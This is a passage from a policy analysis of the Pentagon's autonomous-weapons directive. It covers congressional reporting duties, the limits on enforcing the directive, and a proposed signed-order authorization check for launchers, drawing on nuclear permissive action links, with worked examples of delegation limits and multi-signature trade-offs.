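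The department agreed to write the charter and address the staffing. The GAO confirmed to National Public Radio on 22 October that the department had done neither, though the study had come out only eight days earlier.

### What the department must tell Congress

In three successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defense policy, Congress has required the Defense Department to report on senior review, but it has not made the review itself a statutory requirement.

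| Provision | Enacted | What the Secretary must send the defense committees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, act for fiscal year 2024 | 22 December 2023 | Notice of any change to the directive, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, act for fiscal year 2025 | 23 December 2024 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | By 31 December 2025, then annually through 2029 |
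| Section 1061, act for fiscal year 2026 | 18 December 2025 | Notice of any waiver, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

The annual report must list all the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, with dates, according to DefenseScoop's (2024) description of the bill shortly before it became law. That list could answer the question reporters have been asking since 2019. If officials have approved none, the committees should learn that too.

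The 2026 act extended this report to legal reviews, which is useful because people easily confuse legal review with senior review. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, explain that the law-of-war review, which the department has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, assesses whether a weapon could be used lawfully. Senior review assesses whether the weapon satisfies the department's policy. An official who tells a senator that a munition "has been reviewed" may mean only the legal review.

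A list of approvals alone would leave out every weapon that a sponsor judged exempt, which is probably the largest group and the one where a mistaken judgment would be hardest to spot. The report is also limited to lethal autonomous weapons, while the directive covers force of every kind.

The rule on waivers fills a gap in the directive, which doesn't require the Deputy Secretary to report a waiver outside the department. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the notice must be unclassified, although the Secretary may attach a classified annex. The requirement to state an expected duration is also new. It doesn't oblige the Deputy Secretary to end a waiver, but an official who writes "indefinite" will have to justify that to the committees. The law brings reporting on waivers close to what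 NSPM-11 requires for disfavored AI suppliers.

The 2025 act refers to the directive "or any successor document", whereas the 2026 act refers to "any successor directive". The difference could matter if a reissue moved the review procedure, including the waiver, into a lower-ranking instruction. A Pentagon lawyer could then argue that the duty to notify Congress no longer applied. The argument isn't very strong, since the title of the new section refers more broadly to department "guidance", and courts and committees would probably consider the section's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by changing "directive" to "document".

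None of these reports or notices seems to be public. The first annual report was due on 31 December 2025, but the Congressional Research Service described the requirement almost three months later without citing a report. It also still found no public confirmation that lethal autonomous weapons existed. If the committees had received a report by then, it evidently hadn't given the service anything it could publish. There may have been no changes to the directive to notify the committees about. In August 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list still showed the January 2023 text, with no recorded change.

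The lack of public waiver notices could mean that the Deputy Secretary has issued no waivers since December 2025, or that the committees received notices and didn't disclose them. The committees could usually discuss an unclassified notice openly, but the law doesn't require the department to publish it.

Some senators are uneasy about how fast the Defense Department is adopting AI. At a hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a speed the directive "was not designed to contemplate". On 21 September three Democrats, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote of their "growing concern" that defense and intelligence agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of governance.

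### Amending, breaching and enforcing the directive

The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can amend or cancel the directive with a signature, and the law on notifying Congress doesn't require the Department of Defense to wait for a response before acting on the change.

A Secretary can also try to change policy without amending the directive. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that the department's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. That seems wrong, or at least premature, because the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy three weeks later, and the department's August list recorded no amendment. The concern is still reasonable. If a memo told officials to put speed first when applying the directive, the text would stay the same, and the department could argue that it had no "change"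 to report to Congress.

Individuals face only limited legal risk for breaching the directive. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members who violate a lawful general order or regulation can face up to two years' confinement. But according to the Manual for Courts-Martial, regulations that only give general guidelines for conducting military functions may not be enforceable this way. Most of the directive assigns tasks to offices and sets conditions for programs, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to base a charge on it alone. A captain who switched a drone to an unapproved mode would be easier to charge with disobeying a specific order or with dereliction of duty, which Article 92 also covers.

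The civilian officials who run weapons programs and senior review are generally outside military justice. The department can discipline or dismiss a civil servant who records an exemption he knows is wrong, and the President can remove an under secretary. Such an official would risk prison only if he also broke another law, for example by making a false official statement.

People outside the government can rarely enforce the directive in court. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury caused by the breach, and a missed review injures nobody until someone uses the weapon. Even then, the victim would have to show that the review would have made a difference. Courts do sometimes make agencies follow their own rules, a principle that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1954 immigration decision in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*. But they apply it mainly to rules that protect individuals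 or have the force of law, and are reluctant to let outsiders enforce an agency's internal management policies.

Lawsuits over military decisions face further obstacles. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the United States had wrongly destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, because it considered the justification for the attack a political question. A case about senior review might be simpler in one respect, since a judge can determine whether three officials signed a document without second-guessing the choice of a military target. But the plaintiff would first have to find out that the signatures were missing, and the department doesn't discuss individual weapons.

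A manufacturer might have the best chance of suing under the directive, because it could show a financial loss if it lost a contract to a rival whose munition had skipped a required review. Such a lawsuit would be a strange way to enforce a policy meant to prevent accidents, and a court might still decide that the directive gave the company no rights.

### Program offices, weapons and the officials in charge

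The directive probably binds program offices as a procedure. A colonel who manages a munitions program can't waive senior review or rewrite the rules, and his superiors can withhold approval until he produces the right documents. The 2023 requirement for written determinations strengthens this, because a sponsor must now attach a name to any claim that a weapon is exempt. However, most of the public evidence is of people staying away from senior review, some because they thought the rules were stricter than they are, and there is almost no evidence of anyone completing it.

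An auditor could test how binding the directive has been without publishing anything secret. The GAO has obtained answers about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. If Congress asked, the GAO could sample autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, check whether each had a written determination before formal development and fielding, and compare any claimed exemption with the software's actual modes. A public summary could report the number of missing or doubtful determinations without naming a weapon.

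There is much less reason to think the directive limits which weapons the department ends up with. It rules out no type of autonomous weapon, and nobody has publicly identified a weapon that the three officials refused or sent back for changes. The review may still make a difference, since the working group may persuade sponsors to fix a design before the formal request. A complete list of approvals wouldn't settle the question, because ten approvals and no refusals could result from either careless reviewers or well-prepared sponsors. Comparing the first version of each request with the version the officials signed would be more informative.

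The directive does least to restrain the people who control the policy. The Under Secretary for Policy's office wrote it, and the same under secretary approves weapons at both stages and chooses the working group's chair. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review or sign an amendment that makes the waiver unnecessary.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). He cited new capabilities, what adversaries can do and lessons from Iran, and he expected the policy to change more often than before. He may well be right that weapons as different as mine-clearing robots and space-based interceptors need different rules. But he is one of the officials whose decisions the policy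 is supposed to constrain, and a condition he finds unsuitable for a particular weapon may be dropped in the next revision.

Hegseth has been more openly impatient. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, he said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. He could still enforce senior review strictly, and nothing public shows that he has set it aside, but neither the directive nor the reporting laws would stop him from doing so. The defense committees could respond with hearings, delays to nominations or funding cuts, but they might not learn of a waiver until 30 days after the Deputy Secretary signed it, when a unit could already be using the weapon.

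## How a machine could check command authorization

American nuclear weapons already carry a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters a code from higher command. A PAL does much less than supporters of authorization checks want for autonomous weapons, but its history shows what such a check can do and which decisions people still have to make.

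### The lock on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. Only the President could lawfully authorize their use, but physical controls were weak. At one German airfield, visiting inspectors reportedly found an armed aircraft with a German pilot in the cockpit and only one American sentry, armed with a carbine, to stop him. President Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements were legal, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser halted further deliveries until plans for the locks were under way.

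On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands. The order was National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It rested on advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims, each harder to engineer than the one before:

- stop a deranged individual
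- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- make the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the equipment of 1962 would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Protection against seizure needed more research. He didn't assess the legal and political requirements, which he called "beyond the scope of my review".

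The program would cost about $23 million, which he considered small. It included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear projectile, because the weapon was so small and troops might fire it from so close to the front. Engineers who wanted to put a check inside a cheap loitering munition would have a similar problem.

A permissive action link (PAL) checks only that someone has the code. It doesn't identify that person, and once open it doesn't restrict the target. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes the devices as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin pieced together what is publicly known about later models. Their codes have six or twelve digits, and too many wrong entries permanently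 disable the weapon. Different codes open different groups of weapons, so a headquarters can release some and leave the rest locked.

How strict the lock is depends on who holds the code. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without a lock, and the officer could misuse it about as easily. If a distant headquarters held the code, the weapon would be unusable until a message arrived, which Wiesner called "a communication and management problem".

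The Congressional Research Service explains that the codes the President carries identify him to military officials, who then transmit his order. Bellovin reports that air bases hold the PAL codes separately, in encrypted form. Proving that an order is genuine and unlocking a weapon are therefore separate steps, and a PAL performs only the unlocking.

### The always/never problem

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, described the basic difficulty to senators in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A nuclear force must always work when the President orders its use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy may be tempted to strike first. It must also never work by accident or without authorization. He calls this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, if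 the President gives lower commanders launch authority in advance, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing him, but more people can start a nuclear war by mistake.

The American military opposed PALs at first. According to Bellovin, it resented the suggestion that troops couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. The generals accepted PALs when they realized they could station locked weapons near the front with less risk that the Soviets would capture and use them. A check on autonomous weapons might win support in a similar way. A division commander who would never give a junior officer free use of long-range munitions might let that officer use them if they worked only inside an area the commander had set.

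But installation was slow. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and in 1981 half the locks in service were mechanical combination locks.

Feaver ranks people above procedures and procedures above technology. The lock is hardware, the rules about who receives its codes are "software", and the people who apply those rules are "wetware". He warns of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that nobody above them fully understands.

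A disputed story about American missiles shows how procedure can undermine a working lock. The former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years, which would mean the lock kept out almost nobody who knew the procedure. Bellovin objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused PALs with other "use control systems", and the Air Force later denied that it had ever used such a code.

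None of this equipment checks whether an order is lawful. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017), the former head of US Strategic Command told the same hearing that the duty to refuse illegal orders also applies to nuclear crews. Codes can help show that an order comes from the right authority, but commanders and their lawyers have to judge whether it is legal. They must consider whether the attack is necessary, whether it distinguishes military targets from civilians and whether the harm would be proportionate.

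Their role is also limited. The Congressional Research Service says the President does not need anyone's agreement to order a launch, and that legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. If enemy missiles were on their way, he might have less than ten minutes to decide.

### An order that a conventional weapon could read

Nuclear authorization starts with one person and may never be given. The network that supports it consists of some 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to one estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. In a conventional war, hundreds of officers may give thousands of orders over ordinary radios. A secret number shared among that many people wouldn't stay secret for long, and it wouldn't show which of them had used it.

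Digital signatures suit this situation better. An officer holds a private key, normally inside a card or other device that never reveals it, and uses it to sign an order. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed the order and that the text hasn't changed since. The weapon needs only public keys, so an enemy who took the weapon apart would not find a key that could sign new orders. According to Bellovin, engineers built a prototype PAL with this kind of cryptography in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it.

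The design that follows is hypothetical, though its parts are ordinary. Browsers check similar chains of signed certificates whenever they open a secure website. Each attack order would contain:

- the unit and type of munition
- a target class, such as armored vehicles
- an area, given as map coordinates
- a time window in which the munition may attack
- an expiry, the latest time at which the unit may launch
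- a serial number, which lets the launcher recognize an order it has already carried out
- the officer's signature, with the signed grants that gave him his authority.

A grant is a commander's statement that a subordinate may order certain attacks. The main rule is that nobody can grant more authority than he holds. Suppose a commander may attack target classes *C* in area *A* during period *T*. If he grants a subordinate classes *C′*, area *A′* and period *T′*, the grant is valid only if *C′* ⊆ *C*, *A′* ⊆ *A* and *T′* ⊆ *T*, where ⊆ means "lies within or equals". The same test applies to the final order.

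Before launch, the control system would take these steps:

1. Confirm that the chain begins with a key the department installed in the system.
2. Verify the signature on every grant and on the order.
3. Compare each grant with the one above it, and the order with the last grant.
4. Check the clock, the serial number and the latest list of withdrawn keys and grants.
5. Release the munition or refuse, and record the order, the chain, the time and the reason for any refusal.

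The check has to sit at a point every launch must pass through, the general lesson Bellovin drew from his study of PALs. For a small munition, that point is probably the launcher, which has more room and power and can keep the record after the munition destroys itself. The munition would carry the area and time limits and apply them in flight.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system for AI agents, which it defines to include autonomous weapons. A mission plan would become a "smart legal instrument" that software can evaluate. The weapon would receive its limits before launch and could use force only if each designated officer's check allowed it. The proposal ties every machine to an identifiable person. *Meaningful human command* (2023) addresses a similar concern and suggests that a commander issue "advance control directives". In this account,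 a weapon acting far from its commander, hours after he gave his instructions, is still under command if an identifiable person directs it and answers for what it does.

### One order and one refusal

In this example, a captain commands the battery that launches the munition that searches a three-kilometer square for tanks for up to an hour. The chain of command is simplified: the captain reports to a brigade commander, who reports to the combatant commander. Positions are measured in kilometers east and north of the map's southwest corner, and the border with a neighboring country lies 60 kilometers east of that corner. The combatant commander has reserved for himself the authority to approve any attack within ten kilometers of the border.

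| Document and signer | Targets | Kilometers east | Kilometers north | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant commander's grant to the brigade | Armored vehicles and air-defense radars | 0 to 50 | 0 to 40 | 1 to 7 May |
| Brigade commander's grant to the captain | Armored vehicles | 28 to 48 | 10 to 30 | 06:00 on 3 May to 06:00 on 5 May |
| Captain's order | Armored vehicles | 40 to 43 | 20 to 23 | Attack from 14:00 to 15:00 on 3 May, launch by 14:10 |

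Every limit in the captain's order lies within the brigade commander's grant, and every limit in that grant lies within the combatant commander's. The signatures are genuine. When the captain launches at 14:05, the launcher records the three signers and releases the munition, which must stop at 15:00 whether or not it has found a tank.

Later that afternoon, scouts report more tanks farther east. The captain orders a search of the square from 46 to 49 kilometers east. His key and signature are valid, the target class is right and the time is within his two days. But the square extends one kilometer past his eastern limit of 48, so the launcher rejects the order and reports the reason.

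Six of the nine square kilometers were inside his area, but the launcher should refuse the whole order, rather than cut the square down to that part, so that a person chooses the new area. The captain might have chosen the square because the tanks were at its eastern end, and a munition confined to the western part could miss them and find something else.

The captain can also tell from the reason for the refusal whom to call. The brigade commander's authority extends to 50 kilometers, so he can sign a wider grant if he agrees with the attack. If the tanks had been between 49 and 52 kilometers east, the request would have had to go to the combatant commander instead. The launcher's check takes perhaps a second, but the officers may need twenty minutes, and the tanks may have moved again by then.

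That delay is a drawback of the rule, but most of it exists already because the captain was never allowed to attack near the border on his own authority. Without the check he could do so anyway, through haste or a misread map, and his superiors would find out afterwards.

### How many signatures to require

For the most dangerous attacks, a commander might want more than one person's approval. Suppose an attack near the border needs signatures from a panel of three officers. Each is reachable 95 percent of the time and, when reachable, signs every valid order. Each would also sign an improper order 10 percent of the time, through carelessness, deception or bad intent. If the three act independently, the probabilities are easy to calculate.

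| Rule | Valid orders that get through | Improper orders that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.1% |

The probability that all three officers can be reached is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. Under the any-two rule, an order also gets through when exactly one officer is out of reach, which adds 3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.135. The calculation for improper orders is the same, with 0.1 in place of 0.95 and 0.9 in place of 0.05.

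Requiring approval from any two of three officers blocks fewer valid orders than relying on a single officer, because one absence doesn't block an order. It also stops more improper orders, because one officer's bad decision isn't enough to approve one. Requiring all three stops even more improper orders but blocks about one valid order in seven.

Whether the all-three rule's extra safety justifies blocking more valid orders depends on how rare improper orders are and how much harm they do. In the earlier campaign of 10,000 orders, two of them improper, the all-three rule would block about 1,426 valid orders and the any-two rule about 72. The all-three rule would reduce the expected number of improper attacks from 0.056 under the any-two rule to 0.002, so it would block about 25,000 more valid orders for each additional improper attack it prevents.

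That trade-off makes sense only for the most serious attacks, so requiring the same number of signatures for every autonomous weapon would be a mistake. The department could reserve the stricter rules for a few kinds of attack and let a single officer approve the rest.

### When three signers amount to one

These figures assume that the officers decide independently, and a military hierarchy is designed to limit independence. Officers on the panel may share a superior who writes their evaluations, gives them orders and can remove them. Suppose this superior pressures all three to sign 5 percent of improper orders, and they all give in. They decide the other cases separately, and each officer still signs 10 percent of improper orders overall. The all-three rule now lets through 5.0 percent of improper orders instead of 0.1 percent, and the any-two rule lets through 5.8 percent. Requiring the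 third signature therefore adds little protection, but it still blocks just as many valid orders.

A superior who can replace people has an even better chance of getting all three signatures. Suppose he can try up to ten candidates for each post, and each candidate has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to sign. He then has a 65 percent chance of filling any one post with someone who will sign, and about a 28 percent chance of filling all three. Nixon needed to go through only three officials in 1973 to get the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. Replacing people takes time and attracts attention, which offers some protection, but if he succeeds, the launcher still receives three valid signatures.

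Bellovin reports that the Soviet Union declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, and relied on three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. The three belonged to separate hierarchies, so no general could command all of them. But in August 1991 the defense minister and the head of the KGB joined the same coup. Separate hierarchies are much less effective against leaders acting together than against a rogue colonel.

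An American design could give one key to somebody outside the chain of command, such as a judge or a member of Congress. He would be harder to dismiss, though also harder to reach at night, and he might know little about the attack. Feaver told the senators that proposals to require more officials' approval for a nuclear launch raise constitutional questions about usurping the President's authority. An outside veto over conventional attacks would raise similar questions. (Whether acquisition rules or a statute could impose any of this is a separate matter.)

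Communications can fail together too. If the three officers work in one headquarters and the enemy jams it, none of them can sign. In the extreme case, where the officers are always either all reachable or all unreachable, the any-two rule lets through 95 percent of valid orders, the same as a single officer would. The department would have to put the signers in different places, on different networks, to get the 99.3 percent in the table.

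### Lost contact, captured keys and old orders

A unit that has lost its radio link can still use a signed order. The launcher holds the public keys and the order includes its chain of grants, so the control system can check everything except whether someone has since withdrawn the authority. In the example, the captain's battery could have kept ordering attacks in its area until 06:00 on 5 May without hearing from anyone.

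This is advance delegation, and it brings back the always/never problem on a smaller scale. If a ceasefire takes effect at a random moment during a 48-hour grant and the battery is out of contact, its authority outlasts the ceasefire by 24 hours on average. Six-hour grants cut the average to three hours, but the battery would then need seven renewals to cover the same two days. If each renewal were sent once and had a 95 percent chance of arriving, all seven would get through only about 70 percent of the time. If any failed, the battery would be unable to launch for part of the period, perhaps while enemy tanks were approaching.

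A reasonable compromise is to vary the length with the danger. Defense of the battery's own position could have a grant lasting a week, while permission to attack near the border could lapse after an hour. The message itself is rarely the obstacle, since a common type of signature has only 512 bits. (Deeply submerged submarines are an exception. At the one bit a minute that Bellovin gives for messages to them, a single signature would take eight and a half hours.)

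If the enemy captures an officer's key, the damage depends on what that officer could order. The captain's key covers only armored vehicles in one area for two days. His superiors can withdraw it, but a launcher that is out of contact won't receive the withdrawal, so short grants help here too. Losing a key from the top of the chain would be far more dangerous. The department could split each of those keys among several holders, require a minimum number of them to sign, and keep the parts well away from the front.

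An order can also be genuine but out of date. A message may arrive six hours late, which the expiry time would catch, or an operator may resend yesterday's order by mistake, which the serial number would catch. These checks require a reliable clock in the launcher and accurate position data in the munition. Designers must decide in advance whether the system should refuse or continue when either is in doubt. Refusal is usually safer for an attack far from friendly troops, but it may not be for a battery about to be overrun.

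Some officers would lighten this burden by signing wider grants than necessary. A brigade commander tired of night calls could give each captain authority over the whole brigade area for the whole week. Every order would then pass and the record would look perfect, but the check would barely constrain the captains. This is Feaver's paradox, arising even though every grant is legitimate. The record would at least let an inspector see how wide the grants had become, which is hard to reconstruct from radio calls.

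### What the check cannot establish

The control system compares signatures, sets and numbers. It can answer questions that people have already put into that form.

| Question | What the machine can verify | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which key signed the order | Whether the officer signed freely, or someone else had his card |
| Delegation | Whether each grant lies within the one above it | Whether the grant at the top was lawful |
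| Limits | Whether the ordered area, time and target class are permitted | Whether the limits were sensible, and whether the thing in the sights really is a tank |
| Necessity | Nothing beyond a signed statement that someone considered it | Whether the attack serves a legitimate military purpose |
| Proportionality | Nothing beyond a signed statement that someone considered it | Whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive |
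| Disputed authority | Whose key the department installed | Who has the legal right to command |

Software can enforce some legal protections as limits. A launcher could refuse any search area that contains a hospital on an official list by making another comparison of coordinates. The check would be wrong if the list was wrong, and the girls' school in Iran was mislabeled in this kind of data.

Proportionality is harder to turn into a limit. Suppose the captain's square contains two tanks and a farmhouse where a family may be sheltering. Whether to attack depends on how much the tanks matter that afternoon, how likely it is that the family is there, and whether waiting an hour would solve the problem. The system could require a lawyer's signature before release. That might be worthwhile because it would ensure that a lawyer had seen the order, but it wouldn't ensure that the lawyer's advice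 was correct.

An order can therefore pass every check and still be a war crime. Feaver asked whether the people who receive an authentic nuclear order would also recognize it as legal. The officer who launches a conventional autonomous weapon is often the last person able to ask whether the order is legal, and a screen that displays "authorized" may discourage him from asking. The display would be less misleading if it showed only the facts that the system had checked, such as "signed by the brigade commander, valid until 06:00".

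The hardest cases are at the top of the chain. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols for AI agents can show that an agent had technical authorization to act, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. In the example, the chain starts with the combatant commander's grant, which the launcher accepts because his key is on the installed list. Every signature below the President would therefore still verify even if he had no legal power to begin the war.

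People may also disagree about who commands. During the Moscow coup, Yeltsin decreed that the forces on Russian territory were under his command, and soldiers had to decide whether to follow him or the defense ministry. A launcher can't make that choice and would accept orders from whoever controlled the installed keys.

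## Whether acquisition rules or statutes could require the check

No American rule appears to require a conventional weapon to check who authorized its orders. The Pentagon has had such a rule for nuclear weapons for decades, in an internal directive much like Directive 3000.09. The department could therefore require the check for autonomous weapons without an act of Congress, though it could also withdraw the requirement.

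### The nuclear precedent

Directive 3150.02 governs nuclear weapons surety, the department's term for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. It sets four standards for every nuclear weapon system. One requires "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon except when competent authority directs it. The others cover accidents, inadvertent launch and physical security. A safety group studies each system before it becomes operational and periodically afterward.

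The standard specifies a result but not how to achieve it. Acceptable measures include a coded lock and the two-person rule, which bars anyone from being alone with a weapon. That flexibility works for a few thousand closely guarded weapons handled by screened crews. The same words would achieve less in Directive 3000.09, because the sponsor of a cheap munition could claim a sentence in the training manual as its positive measure. A rule for autonomous weapons would have to require that a machine perform the check.

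The Defense Department also shares responsibility for nuclear surety with the Energy Department, which designs and builds the warheads, so a defense secretary who wanted to drop a lock would have to persuade people who don't work for him. No outside department has a similar role for loitering munitions.

### The nearest clauses in the directive

The Department of Defense already requires its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee safety and reliability standards with "particular attention" to interference by unauthorized parties. Relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's technology, and the auditable material could include a record of who signed each order. A weapon that can't finish an attack within its commander's limits must stop or get more operator input, so the directive already allows for a weapon sometimes stopping before it completes an attack. But the operator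 who supplies that input may be the captain who has exceeded his authority.

The check would fit better in the testing rules. They refer to a "state transition matrix", which shows how a weapon can move from one operating state to another. If the department defined "no valid authorization" as an operating state, testers could look for any path from that state to an attack.

A successful path would be a failure under the directive, since the weapon would not have performed as designed. But the directive defines minimizing failures as reducing *unintended* engagements, and the captain intended his attack. Drafters would have to widen the definition of an unintended engagement to include attacks that nobody with the necessary authority approved.

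The Under Secretary for Policy could start sooner, because the directive lets that official issue guidance on how to implement it. Guidance needs no signature from the Deputy Secretary and arguably wouldn't count as a change that the department must report to Congress. The next under secretary could withdraw the guidance just as easily.

### A model requirement

A workable clause might read:

> An autonomous weapon will not begin an attack unless its control system has confirmed that a current authorization covers that kind of target, that area and that time, and that everyone who passed the authorization down had the power to do so. If the control system cannot confirm this, it will block the attack and display the reason to the operator. It will record every decision. Confirmation does not show that an attack is lawful.

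In Section 4, a requirement to verify command authorization would lapse under a waiver and would not cover weapons exempt from senior review. The requirement belongs in the general design rules in paragraph 1.2.a, which avoid both problems, with an exception for defenses against incoming missiles, which must fire too quickly for the check. Proof that a weapon meets the requirement belongs in Section 4, as an added condition at each stage of senior review.

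Before formal development, the three officials would ask for a design that identifies the point every launch must pass through. They would also ask who will hold the keys, what happens when a unit loses contact, and how many valid orders the check may wrongly block. Before fielding, they would need test results.

| What the testers try | What the officials should see |
|---|---|
| Forged, altered, expired and repeated orders | The launcher refuses each one and records the reason |
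| Genuine orders that exceed the signer's authority | The launcher refuses them, even if most of the area is within his limits |
| Valid orders under jamming, with poor clocks and position data | Wrongful refusals stay below a rate fixed before the test |
| Attempts by skilled technicians to fire the weapon without the check | The attempts fail, even with tools, spare parts and maintenance access |
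| Withdrawal of an officer's authority | Measurements of how long each launcher takes to start refusing, including launchers out of contact |
| Questions to trained crews about the "authorized" display | Crews can explain what the check has not established |

Testing valid orders is inexpensive because a launcher can process them without a munition loaded. If testers send 3,000 valid orders and the launcher accepts them all, they can be about 95 percent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than one in 1,000. (At exactly that rate, the launcher would accept all 3,000 only about 5 percent of the time.) In the earlier campaign of 10,000 orders, a refusal rate that low would block at most about ten attacks instead of 50.

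Random trials are a poor way to estimate the risk of forged orders, because an enemy looks for the one weakness that thousands of trials would miss. The officials would learn more by giving a skilled team several months to try to break in.

The Pentagon recently made a comparable demand for evidence about software. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Teams must also submit an evidence package that records the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

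An authorization check would apply the same principle to orders, which the launcher would treat as unverified until they passed. The instruction would probably also protect the check, since a person would have to approve AI-generated changes to the launcher's signature software. But the instruction's evidence concerns how a team made the code, so the officials would still need to know what the launcher does when it receives a bad order.

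### What "respect the chain of command" supports

Whoever drafts the overdue update could also draw on NSPM-11's call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could mean either that systems should verify authority or that they should merely obey the people at the top.

The case for verification starts with the term "operational authorities." If "chain of command" already meant obeying superiors, that term would add nothing, and lawyers usually assume that drafters meant each term to add something. An operational authority has limits. If a captain may attack only up to kilometer 48, a weapon that attacks at kilometer 49 for him doesn't respect anyone's authority. The memorandum's definition of the chain of command also supports verification, because it refers to "properly designated" individuals and a weapon can't respect a designation it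 has no means of detecting.

On the other side, the memorandum does not instruct anyone to authenticate orders, and its complaints are about suppliers. It calls for AI to be "steerable" and "controllable", which describe AI that does what the user wants. If the White House had intended a new technical requirement for every autonomous weapon, it would probably have mentioned it. The President can also reroute the chain of command under section 162, which suggests that respecting the chain ultimately means carrying out his wishes.

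Even the obedience reading supports part of the check. If a weapon obeys whoever has the controls, a hacker or a disobedient captain can use it against the President's wishes. To obey the President, it has to distinguish his delegates from everyone else. The readings differ on an improper order from the President himself. The memorandum defines the chain of command as acting for a "lawful purpose", so a supporter of verification could say that an order to kill an election opponent falls outside it. Someone who favors obedience would answer that a machine should not judge the President's purposes, and that answer is hard to fault for a machine with the technology of a loitering munition.

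The phrase therefore permits a check on delegation but is too vague to require one. A drafter could cite it to support the model clause, but one who ignored the subject would not clearly have disobeyed the President.

### Requirements documents and contracts

A requirements document lists what a weapon must do, and its most important items are key performance parameters. If the weapon misses one, the department may restructure or cancel the program. Directive 3000.09 has the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs assess military requirements for autonomous weapons, "including applicable Key Performance Parameters". If verified authorization were such a parameter, a program manager under pressure couldn't quietly give it up for longer range or a lower price.

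However, in August 2025 Pentagon leaders ordered the department to dismantle the joint process that had produced most of these documents, leaving the military services to set more of their own requirements. One service might adopt the check while another rejects it. Their launchers might also use incompatible orders, which would be a problem when an Army battery fights under a Navy commander.

Contracts would reach manufacturers more directly. The department could specify the check, refuse to accept the launcher until it passes the tests, and require the manufacturer to fix any way of bypassing the check. The new portfolio office for unmanned systems could write a common specification. According to National Law Review, Hegseth told that office to prototype a new acquisition process linking operators, developers and manufacturers, though the services will still manage most purchases. NSPM-11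 ordered a review of procurement rules within 120 days, and Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract terms.

A contract requiring the check would protect only the customer, which could later drop the requirement. The contracting officer can usually order a design change, including removal of the check, and pay the manufacturer for any extra work. Some prototype agreements, popular for drones because they are quick, fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations, so a clause in those regulations wouldn't automatically apply to them.

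The False Claims Act gives outsiders one way to enforce the check, because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a contractor knowingly makes false claims for payment. An engineer might bring such a case if their company certified a check that it knew didn't work. The case would probably fail if the department had known about the defect and paid anyway, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that such payment is strong evidence that a requirement isn't material. The Act would therefore help enforce the check against a dishonest manufacturer, but not if the department itself no longer wanted it.

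### Who would hold the keys

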